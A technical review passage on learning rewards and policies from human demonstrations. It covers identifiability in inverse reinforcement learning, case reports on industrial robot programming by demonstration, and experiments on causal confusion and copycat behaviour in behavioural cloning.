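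Prior knowledge of what the reward can depend on may make it identifiable when it otherwise would not be. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, productivity varies independently of the firm's decisions, so the reward cannot be identified without restricting its form. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), two environments were enough to determine all three weights exactly.

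Demonstrators who work in the same environment can still add information if they differ in skill. The earlier demonstrator who always used the top shelf might value the top, middle and bottom shelves at 10, 9 and 0, or at 10, 0 and 9. If an apprentice known to lose at most 2 points puts the box on the middle shelf, that shelf must be worth at least 8, which rules out the second set of values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding demonstrations from such people to those of an optimal expert can greatly reduce the number of rewards that fit.

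Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allow every demonstrator to be suboptimal. Each has a stated limit on how much reward they lose compared with the best policy, and the learner keeps the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. A new demonstrator is certain to narrow this set if they spend enough time on combinations of state and action that nobody has yet shown and their limit is tight enough. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 combinations and the new one spends 20% of their time outside those, a limit below 0.2/50 = 0.004 is enough when rewards are scaled to add up to 1. The set can also narrow when this condition isn't met.

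Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrations from a group of mediocre demonstrators can be enough to recover the full set of rewards that would explain an optimal one. This requires that, for every reward outside that set, some demonstrator's behaviour breaks their stated limit. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two common methods, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and learning from ranked demonstrations, keep an error of fixed size even though their own bound on the error shrinks towards zero.

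But someone has to supply the limits. If the apprentice loses 9 points but the stated limit is 2, the learner will discard the true reward. A limit that is too generous rules out few rewards. A constant reward satisfies every limit, so the learner needs another rule to exclude it.

### Rewards that work in a new environment

In the windy grid, the learner never determined whether the demonstrators liked wind. Rolland and colleagues still used the recovered reward to train a policy for a new pattern of winds, and that policy matched the best one under the true reward. Liking wind can't change how anyone acts in that grid, so the robot doesn't need that information.

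They prove that a set of observed environments generalises to a new one exactly when watching a demonstrator in the new one would not narrow the set of possible rewards. This requirement is weaker than identifying the reward, and it is the relevant one for many robots. But a robot that might have to work in any environment needs the full reward up to a constant.

Teaching in one environment can produce a reward that also works in another, even when the reverse is not true. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same features in different layouts. Teaching in the first grid produces a reward that works in both, but teaching in the second does not rule out some rewards that lead to mistakes in the first, even if the teacher gives unlimited feedback.

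These results assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour return to their two-state world to show why this matters. Suppose one action in state 0 of the second version raises the chance of staying there from 25% to 26%. The pair of environments then passes Rolland and colleagues' test, because the person has a little influence. But with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, someone who gets a point for being in state 1 takes that action 49.8% of the time, and someone who loses a point there takes it 50.2% of the time. A learner would need more than 100,000 recorded choices to tell them apart with 95% confidence. If it mistook the first person for the second, and the robot then worked somewhere it could choose whether to stay in state 1, the robot would usually leave.

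Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of degree. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that leave behaviour there unaffected. Their measure uses the angles between two environments' sets, ignoring the constant shift that both always contain. Small angles mean the second environment leaves almost the same reward changes undetermined as the first. If the angles are large enough and the learner's reward explains the experts in both environments well enough, the reward will work under any transition probabilities.

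Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one expert can survive small changes to the environment. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a change in a single state can undo everything the learner has inferred, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards of limited size that depend on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on where the action leads, as in the example of the cup and the tray.

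*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with Amin and Singh's idea of choosing the environments. The intended setting is a laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The learner first goes through all the available environments because it has too little data to choose between them. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment where the best policy depends most on the parts of the reward it has so far estimated poorly.

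The loss from using the learned reward in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of how many environments there are. The theory requires a long first phase, but a much shorter one worked well in the experiments. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Designers must supply a list of features whose weighted sum is the reward. If the list omits something the demonstrator cares about, choosing environments well will not recover it.

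In games, the learner may not need anyone to rebuild the environment. The algorithm in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* changes its own strategy, which changes the situation the other player faces, and then observes how that player responds.

### The wrong model of the demonstrator

Every method so far relies on an assumption about how the demonstrator turns a goal into actions. Observing the demonstrator in more environments does not remove the need for such an assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann's light-hater example shows.

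Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even a very mild error in the learner's model of the demonstrator can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their longer study of partial identifiability works out which errors each standard model tolerates. A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee if the demonstrator departs from it in any way. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality or the entropy model will still rank all policies correctly if it is wrong about how consistently the demonstrator chooses better actions, but not if it is wrong about anything else. The guarantee mentioned earlier for learners that assume Boltzmann rationality covers a wider range of demonstrators because it concerns only the best policy.

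Skalse and Abate also prove that there is no safe margin for errors about the discount factor or about where actions lead. However small the error, the distance between the true reward and the inferred one can reach about 0.5 or more on their scale from 0 to 1. They illustrate the problem with a slippery floor, and a variant with numbers shows how it works. A demonstrator on a dry floor gets 1 point for each step left and loses 1 for each step right, so they mostly walk left. The learner wrongly believes that 1% of steps slip diagonally. It could explain the same behaviour with a reward of −1 for a clean step left and 199 for a slip to the left, with the signs reversed for steps to the right. By the learner's reckoning, a step left is then worth

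0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1,

just as it is for the demonstrator. But the real floor has no slips, so a robot trained there on this reward would walk right.

Few people would value slipping at 199 points, and a learner that considered only modest rewards would never propose that value. A similar caveat applies to another theorem, in which Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a reward that ranks policies in the opposite order. The proof uses rewards close to zero, which describe people who care very little about the outcome. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such people are unlikely and suggest setting a minimum size for the rewards.

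Restrictions of this kind can limit the error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they choose each bias to do as much damage as possible. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Villin and colleagues similarly find that if the expert is not quite optimal, or the learner misjudges how noisy the expert is, their method's guarantee on transfer worsens in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is under the assumed model.

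A proportional error is small only if the model is nearly right, and real people may be far from the standard models. In *Human irrationality* (2021), which reports the experiments with simulated biases mentioned earlier, Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward at the bottom of a grid because they cannot see the larger one at the top. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality takes this as evidence that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one. If it knew how far ahead the person looked, it would conclude nothing about the top reward from that walk.

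## Case reports from industrial robot programming

Industrial engineers use the term "programming by demonstration" for programming a robot by showing it a task or guiding it through the motions. In the simplest form, called teaching and playback, the robot replays the recorded motions without inferring what the person wanted.

### Teaching and playback

An operator teaches a spray-painting robot by holding the end of its arm and moving the nozzle as if painting the object. The robot stores the motion and later repeats it to paint. In the robot described in the patent *Teaching- playback robot*, on Google Patents, sensors measure five joint angles. Each time the operator presses a switch on the handle, the robot stores these angles, a speed setting and a signal to start or stop the spray. During playback, it calculates positions between the stored ones and moves through them. None of the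 seven stored values describes the object, how the paint lands on it or why the operator moved that way.

Delson (1994), in *Robot Programming by Human Demonstration*, points out that a robot repeats any unnecessary motion in the demonstration every time it does the task. If the operator takes two seconds to swerve around a colleague, the robot will make the same swerve for every object it paints, adding more than half an hour over 1,000 objects.

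Earlier painting robots stored the whole motion, including wobbles. The patented design stores only the points that the operator marks with the switch, mainly to save memory. This removes any wobble between marked points and lets the operator indicate which positions matter. But the robot still returns to a needless point if the operator marked it, and cuts across a curve if the operator forgot to mark points along it.

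Many robots have gears that prevent a person from pushing the arm by hand. Operators move these robots with buttons on a control box called a teach pendant, and the resulting recording has the same limits as one made by guiding the arm by hand.

Plain playback is tolerable as long as the workpiece, the object the robot works on, is always in the same position. If a clamp holds every car door in the same place, a copied motion will paint every door, and a needless movement only wastes time. But if the next door hangs five centimetres to the left, the robot will miss a strip of it and spray the air beside it.

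### Faults in demonstrations

In 1995, Kaiser, Friedrich and Dillmann listed five faults in demonstrations, which Chen (2001) summarises in *Coping with Demonstration Suboptimality in Robot Programming by Demonstration*. *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization* (Sakr, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines three of them: unnecessary, incorrect and unmotivated actions. An action is "unmotivated" when the person is responding to something that the robot's sensors cannot detect. Chen describes the fourth fault as a choice about when to apply an action, whereas *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) describes it as a scenario too limited for the robot to generalise from. The table gives an invented factory example of each fault.

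| Fault | Factory example |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary action | A worker lifts a bracket over a toolbox that someone happened to leave on the bench. |
| Incorrect action | A worker jams a peg against the rim of a hole before finding the opening. |
| Unmotivated action | A worker slows down on hearing a screw start to bind, but the robot has no microphone. |
| Scenario too limited | A worker shows how to unload full trays only, so the robot cannot tell what to do with a half-empty one. |
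| Wrong intention | A worker fully tightens a bolt that should stay loose until a later step. |

Some of these problems are mistakes by the teacher, while others leave the robot unable to tell what a correct action was for. The two can look the same in a recording. For example, lifting a bracket over a stray toolbox produces the same data as lifting it over a permanent part of the machine. According to Sakr and colleagues, Kaiser and his co-authors themselves had difficulty distinguishing incorrect actions from correct ones.

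*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) expresses the problem as a = a* + ε, where a is the action the person demonstrated, a* is the action they wanted the robot to learn, and ε is the error. The robot records only a, so it cannot separate a* from ε without a further assumption.

Klingspor, Demiris and Kaiser (1997) report in *Human-Robot-Communication and Machine Learning* that a person steered a robot's gripper against a workpiece and tried to press with a constant force of 10 newtons. A neural network trained on the recording made the same robot press with a constant force of about 9 newtons, which they attribute to the imperfect demonstration. The target of 10 newtons was in the person's instructions but not in the data. To correct the difference, they let the robot adapt over five more runs, which requires someone to supply an evaluation of its performance.

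A mistake in a demonstration can even complete the task. *$R^3$* (2026), which trains robots to reason in natural language, includes an expert demonstration with an instruction to move a blue cube. The robot unintentionally pushed a blue moon-shaped block instead, which happened to complete the task. A learner that judged the step by its result would have no basis for treating it as an error.

The teacher's comments can supply some of the missing information. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023), people guiding a robot often mentioned when a joint had reached its limit or when they had to pick up a block at a bad angle. Without the comment, an engineer might mistake the angle for part of the technique. A hard push that barely moves the joint gives a similar clue.

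### Comparing repeated demonstrations

Smoothing the recording is an obvious way to remove needless movement, and Delson tried it first. But a single demonstration shows only that its own path is clear, so a smoothed path might hit an obstacle that the person had steered around. He therefore recorded the same task several times and compared the recordings. For a part that moves in a plane past fixed obstacles, his method works as follows:

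1. A person moves the part from the start to the target several times, passing each obstacle on the same side every time.
2. A computer averages the start and end positions, connects every path to these two points, and cuts out any loops.
3. The computer marks the region between the first two paths as free of obstacles.
4. If a further path strays outside this region, the computer enlarges the region to include it.
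5. The computer finds the shortest path from start to target inside the region. It can also keep a margin from the edge to allow for errors in the robot's movement.

The third step needs a proof because the computer has no map of the obstacles. Suppose two paths meet only at the start and the target, and so form a closed loop. Consider a line from a point on an obstacle out to infinity. If both paths pass the obstacle on the same side, the numbers of times they cross this line are both odd or both even, so the total is even. A line from inside a closed loop to infinity crosses the loop an odd number of times, so the point must be outside. The rest of the obstacle must also be outside, because an obstacle partly inside the loop would block one of the paths, and the person moved along both without a collision.

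In Delson's test, a person used a gripper shaped much like the robot's to move a ball between obstacles ten times. Delson asked the person to pass the obstacles consistently and not to worry about unnecessary motion. The demonstrated paths averaged 547 mm, and the shortest was 507 mm. With a margin of 2.5 mm, the method produced a robot path of 449 mm, 18% shorter than the average demonstration and 11% shorter than the shortest. The robot followed this path without touching an obstacle.

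The demonstrations determine where the robot may go, but the preference for short paths comes from the engineer. Delson notes that the engineer could instead choose the quickest path or the one that stays furthest from the obstacles. The choice matters because Delson's region includes every position the person passed through. If the person meant to stay well clear of a fragile part but once came close to it by mistake, the shortest path might follow that mistake, since it tends to run along the edge of the region.

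The method protects the part and the gripper from collisions, but not the rest of the robot's arm. In three dimensions, it still finds a collision-free path, though not necessarily the shortest. The robot never takes a shortcut outside the demonstrated region, however much free space there is.

### When the workpiece moves

Parts on an assembly line do not always arrive in the same position, so Delson extended the method to tasks in which the workpiece shifts slightly between demonstrations. The person brings a ball into contact with the workpiece and slides it across flat surfaces to a target. The person's path varies between demonstrations, partly because the workpiece has shifted and partly because nobody repeats a movement exactly. The robot has to adjust to the workpiece's position, but it doesn't need to copy the rest of the variation.

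Delson writes that "it is not possible to directly measure human intent," so he reasons from cause and effect. People can adapt only to changes they can detect. He therefore counts a variation in the person's path as adaptation if it matches a shift of the workpiece that the person could have detected, and all other variation as inconsistency.

Suppose the surface tilts a little more in one demonstration than in the others. The person's path tilts with it to keep the ball in contact, which is adaptation. If the path also wanders 8 mm sideways across the surface, that is inconsistency. Someone working by touch alone cannot know where the workpiece is until the ball touches it, so all the variation before contact is inconsistency.

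Delson uses the inconsistency between demonstrations, which other researchers had treated as noise to remove, to estimate how much accuracy the task needs. If the person could wander 8 mm sideways and still succeed, the robot can too, but it needs to be precise where all the paths run close together. He treats force the same way. The robot may press within the range of directions in which the person pressed without losing contact, and no harder than the strongest force they used. These ranges help determine how stiff the robot's arm should be, since a stiff arm could damage a part that is slightly out of place and a very yielding one could miss the target.

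This reasoning depends on two assumptions about the person. One is that they use no sense the robot lacks. Delson's robot could measure position and force but had no camera, so people practised with their eyes open, then closed them for the part of the demonstration that required adaptation. Someone with open eyes might see that the workpiece had shifted and adjust before touching it. The computer would treat this adjustment as inconsistency and might allow the robot to be less accurate than the task requires.

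Liu and Asada had earlier studied deburring, the removal of rough edges from metal. According to Delson, they discarded unexplained variation, attributing it to information their sensors had missed. Delson had restricted what the person could sense, so he could interpret such variation as a sign of how much error the task tolerates. The same recording could support either interpretation, so an engineer has to know the conditions under which the person gave the demonstration.

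The other assumption is that the person uses the same strategy in every demonstration, passing each obstacle on the same side and touching the surfaces in the same order. If they pass a post on the left in one demonstration and on the right in the next, the computer will mark a region as clear even though the post stands in the middle of it.

Delson also has to rule out demonstrations that succeed by luck. For example, a person could move straight through the place where an obstacle usually stands because it had shifted away in that run. Even under these conditions, he guarantees success only if the workpiece shifts no further than it did during the demonstrations. He acknowledges that his tasks are simpler than most assembly work because a ball never has to be turned to fit.

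### Several strategies for one task

People left to themselves do not always keep to one strategy. In Chen's *Constructing Task-Level Assembly Strategies in Robot Programming by Demonstration*, a person demonstrated six times how to fit a spindle between two supports. The spindle came from a household paper-towel holder, but the task resembles factory assembly because the spindle must be compressed lengthwise and fitted into tight slots.

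The person got the head of the spindle into the left support in three ways. They moved it straight to the slot, slid the side of the spindle along the right support as a guide, or rested the head against the left support until the other end was in. They also fitted the other end in three ways, by pushing it forward while pivoting the spindle, creeping over the front lip of the support, or moving directly to the slot.

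Chen divided each demonstration into a sequence of contact states, such as "side of the spindle touching the right support", and joined the six sequences into one network. The robot can take any route through this network, including one that combines parts of different demonstrations. A computer assigns each step a cost and looks for the cheapest route. The cost is a weighted sum of four measures:

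- the distance moved, which predicts the time the step takes;
- a measure of unreliability, which is higher when the spindle is freer to move and when more wrong steps are possible;
- a fixed charge for every step, because each one takes computation;
- a charge for steps that the person seldom used.

For a step that the person used N times, the last charge is (M − N)⁴ + 1, where M is the count for the most common step. The charge is therefore 1 for the most common step, 17 for a step used two fewer times, and 82 for a step used three fewer times. Giving this charge a high weight makes the robot stick closely to the person's habits.

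By changing the weights, Chen obtained four routes and had a robot attempt each one ten times.

| What the weights favour | How the head goes in | How the other end goes in | Successes in 10 attempts | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | straight to the slot | straight to the slot | 6 | 34.3 |
| Little computation | sliding along the support | straight to the slot | 7 | 39.1 |
| All four equally | sliding along the support | creeping over the lip | 8 | 42.0 |
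| Reliability, or frequent use | sliding along the support | pushing forward | 10 | 52.7 |

If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the robot needs more time per success on the fastest route (about 57 seconds) than on the most reliable one (52.7 seconds). In a factory, a failure might also damage a part or stop the line.

Ten attempts per route are too few to measure reliability precisely. If the fastest and slowest routes were equally reliable, all four of their failures would fall on one route about 9% of the time. Chen's account of the failures is more informative. Three happened when the spindle slipped into a different contact state as it pivoted, and the fourth happened when its head clipped the edge of the slot. On the slowest route, contact with the supports held the spindle in place during both movements.

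This kind of detail is the main strength of a case report on a single task. The researcher can examine each failure and talk to the demonstrator, so the report can establish that a problem occurs and often explain how. But a single task, such as Delson's with the balls or Chen's with the spindle, cannot show how common the problem is in factories or how well a method would work on other tasks, particularly when the researcher chose the task to suit the method.

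### A habit with a hidden benefit

Chen included frequency because people tend to repeat what works for them. He assumes, without proving it, that the same strategies will work for the robot.

The person often began by bringing the long, flat side of the spindle against the right support. Chen's reliability measure favoured the next movement, in which the support guides the spindle. But the person gave another reason for starting this way. The flat side has such a large contact area that the first touch succeeds even if the spindle's position is slightly uncertain. None of Chen's other measures represented this benefit, but a robot that copied the habit would gain it. Children who copy an adult's seemingly needless actions may sometimes benefit in the same way.

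Chen takes this as support for counting how often people use a step. But the computer chose the same route whether the weights favoured frequency or reliability, so the robot would have gained the benefit without any count of habits. A better test would use a task where frequency and reliability favour different routes. The reason the habit was useful also became clear only when the person explained it.

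Even so, the example is a reason to be cautious about cleaning recordings automatically. Chen's thesis describes a filter by Kaiser and Dillmann that removes movements below a certain size and movements that the person later reverses. Such a filter can make a recording more efficient, much as cutting out the initial pauses helped Cowling's robot arm, but it removes small movements whether or not they served a purpose.

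Visible mistakes can be useful too. In *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016), demonstrators failed to grasp objects, dropped them or bumped the arm into shelves, and then tried to recover. The training data included these attempts, even those that never succeeded, and the robot learned to correct its own mistakes. If the experimenters had removed the errors and the corrections that followed, the robot would have had no examples of how to recover.

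### The same error every time

Delson and Chen both treat repetition as a sign that something matters. Delson's robot program includes whatever all the demonstrations share, and the most common step ranks best on Chen's frequency measure. Sakr and colleagues object to using consistency as a measure of quality, because people who misunderstand what the robot learns may make the same error every time. They cite earlier work for this objection and did not measure how often such repeated errors occur.

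Suppose a factory removed a clamp last year, but a worker still lifts every part over the spot where it was. The paths in ten demonstrations would all rise there. Delson's method would make the robot rise there too, and if the paths were close together, it would also treat the movement as requiring precision. Ten more demonstrations from the same worker would only reinforce the mistake.

In the equation a = a* + ε, averaging many recordings recovers the intended action a* only if the errors ε average to zero. If the person in the force experiment always pressed with about 9 newtons, averaging a hundred recordings would give a precise estimate of 9 newtons, even if the intended force was different.

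Sakr and colleagues propose judging demonstrations by how well a robot performs after learning from them. They asked 27 people to guide a robot's arm to buttons on a box, trained a model on each set of demonstrations, and calculated how often the resulting movements would reach a button without a collision. Success on the demonstrated buttons predicted success on 49 new targets well, with a correlation of 0.85.

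This test would expose a consistent error that made the robot miss the button or hit the box, but not the needless lift over the missing clamp, because the part still arrives safely. Delson's method would need only one demonstration in which someone carries the part straight across, since the region would then include the direct path.

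## Controlled experiments on policies trained to copy an expert

A case report can trace a robot's needless movement to a worker's habit, but it rarely shows what the robot would have learned without that habit. To find out, researchers can train two policies that differ in only one respect. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two identical neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked.

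Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the brake light is on. Since the light comes on only after the car brakes, this rule cannot make the network start braking for a pedestrian. This error is called causal confusion, and its telltale symptom is that the policy drives worse when given more information.

A human passenger could tell that the driver was braking for the pedestrian. But behavioural cloning trains a policy to match the recorded actions, and "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" give the same action in nearly every frame, so the training barely distinguishes between them.

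### What the expert reacts to

De Haan and colleagues explain the failure with a causal graph. At each moment the learner receives inputs, such as the pedestrian's position and the state of the light, and the expert takes an action. Some inputs cause the action, and the rest are nuisance variables, which the expert ignores.

The previous situation and action influence the inputs and, through them, the expert's next action. If the driver was braking a moment ago, the light is on now. The pedestrian is probably still in the road, so the driver will probably keep braking. The light therefore predicts the next action without affecting it.

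Once the policy is driving, its own actions replace the expert's in this graph. If it has not braked, the light is off, whether or not someone is in the road. The light no longer predicts the right action, but the pedestrian is still just as good a reason to brake, so a policy that relied only on the true causes would still work.

An experimenter could identify the true causes by intervening. If someone switched the brake light on by hand on an empty road, the driver would not brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must contain the correct causal graph.

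Statistics on the recordings alone may not be enough to identify which inputs the expert used. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard test on MountainCar, a simple game in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The test checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous situation and action are known. On their own, the two inputs that the expert used carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the next action, and a nuisance input carried 0.65. Given the previous step, all three fell below 0.03 bits, and the nuisance input had the most. The test would therefore indicate that the expert used none of them. It fails because the previous step already determines the car's current position and speed, so observing them adds almost no information.

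### Adding the previous action

To induce causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues gave the learner the expert's previous action as an extra input. They used MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the list of numbers the policy received, and gave a comparison policy random noise in its place. In the Atari games, they displayed the previous action as a small symbol on the screen, and the comparison policy received the ordinary screen. Nothing indicated to the learner which part of its input held the extra information. Each pair of policies had the same network design and the same demonstrations, which came from an expert trained by reinforcement learning.

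All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, policies that did not see the previous action earned rewards closer to the expert's, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted held-out actions better than the one that did not, but played worse.

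Since the network and the demonstrations were the same, the extra input must have caused the difference. The result also shows why collecting more demonstrations can be an inefficient solution. The previous action still predicts the next one very well however many demonstrations the expert provides, and the learner has to learn from the few moments when the expert does something new. Driving researchers had already seen policies get worse when given a car's past movements.

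### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The first trains a single network to act on any subset of its inputs. For each training example, the computer picks a random subset, sets the other inputs to zero and gives the network a list of the inputs it kept. MountainCar has three inputs (position, speed and the planted one), so the network learns eight policies at once, one of which uses only position and speed.

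The second stage looks for the subset that the expert really used. If the learner can practise, the search goes as follows:

1. Choose a subset, favouring inputs that have done well so far.
2. Play one episode with the policy for that subset.
3. Record the total reward.
4. Estimate from all the episodes how much each input helps or hurts, and repeat.

The fourth step keeps the search manageable by assuming that each input adds a fixed amount to a subset's score. For Pong, the computer first compressed each image into 30 numbers, which have more than a billion subsets, but the search had to estimate only about 30 weights.

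Alternatively, the learner can collect situations by acting with a mixture of the policies, then ask what the expert would do in the situations where the policies disagree most. It then prefers the subsets whose policies best match the answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, practice led to the correct subset within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy by trial and error until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. MountainCar subtracts a point per step, so scores closer to zero are better. In one MountainCar test, the policy scored −137 after 30 practice episodes and −140 after 20 questions to the expert.

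The usual way to consult an expert during training is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the expert's advice on situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act and record the situations it encounters.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each one.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and repeat.

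DAgger would help the driving network because the network's mistakes produce the missing examples. When the car rolls towards a pedestrian with its brake light off, the expert answers "brake". After enough such answers, the light no longer predicts braking well. But DAgger cannot select the questions that are relevant to the light. De Haan and colleagues found that it needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn rewards similar to those from their own search. Their search needs fewer answers because it only has to choose among policies that the network has already learned.

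Searching by asking the expert questions did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well. Searching through practice raised rewards in all three games, but it requires a score, which the games provide. A robot's teacher would have to devise one, and a teacher who can score every attempt has already stated much of the intent that the demonstrations left open.

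The method also needs each input to represent only one thing. When de Haan and colleagues blended MountainCar's three inputs so that each number contained part of the previous action, the scores fell to −145 with practice and −165 with questions. No subset of the blended numbers excludes the previous action while keeping everything else. Camera images have the same problem, and the compression meant to separate their contents also reduced performance somewhat, even without a planted symbol.

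### The copycat problem

Even without a planted symbol, a policy can usually infer the expert's last action from two successive camera frames, because they show how the car is moving. The policy can then learn to repeat that action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the copycat problem. The paper gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action predicts every action in the recording correctly except the one that sets the car moving, but a stationary car driven by that policy never moves.

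Wen and colleagues expect this to happen when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can infer the previous action from its inputs. They tested the idea on six simulated robots. The policies saw only the joint positions in the last two frames, so they needed both frames to judge speed. Wen and colleagues then trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The cloned policies were more predictable than the expert on all six robots. On Hopper, the prediction error for the cloned policy was about an eighth of that for the expert. Cloned policies that were more predictable tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward.

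The behaviour was sometimes easy to see. One two-legged robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some copies of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move, much like Cowling's arm.

Hiding all information about the previous action would be a crude solution. At most moments the right action resembles the last one, so a policy without that information would struggle to choose well. Wen and colleagues remove only the surplus, meaning whatever the policy knows about the previous action beyond what the correct next action already implies. They train three networks together:

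- An encoder turns the recent frames into a short summary.
- A decoder chooses the next action from the summary.
- An adversary tries to work out the previous action from the summary and the expert's actual next action.

Training penalises the encoder when the adversary correctly guesses the previous action. Suppose the driver accelerates in two successive frames. The adversary is given the second action and can guess the first from it, so removing the information they share from the summary would not reduce the penalty. When the car sets off, the next action is "accelerate" and the previous one was "brake". A summary that reveals "brake" improves the adversary's guess, so the encoder learns to leave it out. Formally, the encoder maximises H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t), the uncertainty about the previous action given the summary e_t and the next action a_t. Wen and colleagues also add noise to the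 summary and penalise the encoder for every bit of information it passes on.

The table gives average rewards for four of the robots.

| Robot | Cloning, one frame | Cloning, two frames | Adversarial training | Search over inputs | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | not feasible | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 145 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
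| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 474 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 714 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

Adversarial training also beat ordinary cloning on the other two robots, although on Humanoid it scored only 671, compared with the expert's 4,963. It used only the recorded demonstrations, and its results were comparable to DAgger's with 100 queries. DAgger did better with 1,000 queries, which suggests that copying was not the only problem. Even without the adversary, the noise and the penalty per bit improved on two-frame cloning for five of the six robots, so part of the gain came from restricting information in general.

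On Hopper, a version that used only the adversary earned more than twice the reward of ordinary behavioral cloning (683 against 293), even though its error in predicting held-out actions was more than ten times as high.

Engineers using the method have to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method did not significantly improve policies that worked from camera images.

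### When the expert knows more than the learner

A history can mislead a policy in another way. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) considers drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when it predicts ice. The learner has no forecast, but in the recordings fast driving is good evidence that the road is clear. When the learner drives, it may treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

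In a numerical example, a slot machine has five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is good and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A learner that doesn't know which arm is good should start by giving each a 20% chance of being the good one.

Suppose the learner pulls an arm at random and wins nothing. The chance that this is the good arm should fall to about 8%. But a learner that has perfectly modelled the demonstrations raises that chance to 33%, because an expert who pulled an arm probably had a reason to. It will tend to pull the same arm again.

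This learner already interprets the recordings correctly, so more of them would not help. It must be trained not to treat its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew. DAgger does this by having the expert correct the learner after the learner's own pulls. Vuorio and colleagues instead let the learner explore the environment and learn to infer the hidden fact from the consequences of actions, such as whether an arm paid out.

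### Recording where the expert looks

Gaze is a cheaper source of information about what the expert reacted to. GABRIL, a method from Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, records players' eye movements while they demonstrate. A computer turns the gaze in each frame into a soft-edged map of the places the player looked at, including weaker traces from the frames just before and after. Training then minimises

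cloning loss + λ × gaze loss,

where the gaze loss measures how far the network's own areas of high activity are from the player's map, and λ sets how much this counts. The finished policy does not need an eye tracker.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. They trained eight policies per game and method, with and without an added display of the previous action. With ordinary cloning, the display lowered the average score in every game, by 1% in Freeway and 64% in DemonAttack. GABRIL scored 27.1% higher than cloning on average with the display and 13.0% higher without it. Adding a method that uses gaze to choose which parts of the network to switch off during training raised these gains to 32.7% and 22.7%.

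GABRIL usually did not make up for the damage caused by the display. In 11 of the 15 games, it still scored lower with the display than ordinary cloning did without it. In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved the driving score by a little over 8% on both familiar and new routes. However, Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one policy per method and chose tasks that seemed likely to cause confusion.

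The planted display suits this method because a player has no reason to look at it. Brake lights and other cars are harder cases, since people also look at things that do not affect their decisions. Gaze also does not show which property of an object mattered. A teacher who grips a green ball looks at it whether they want it for its colour or its shape. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that their method is not designed to stop a policy from copying past actions.

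### Long histories in current robot policies

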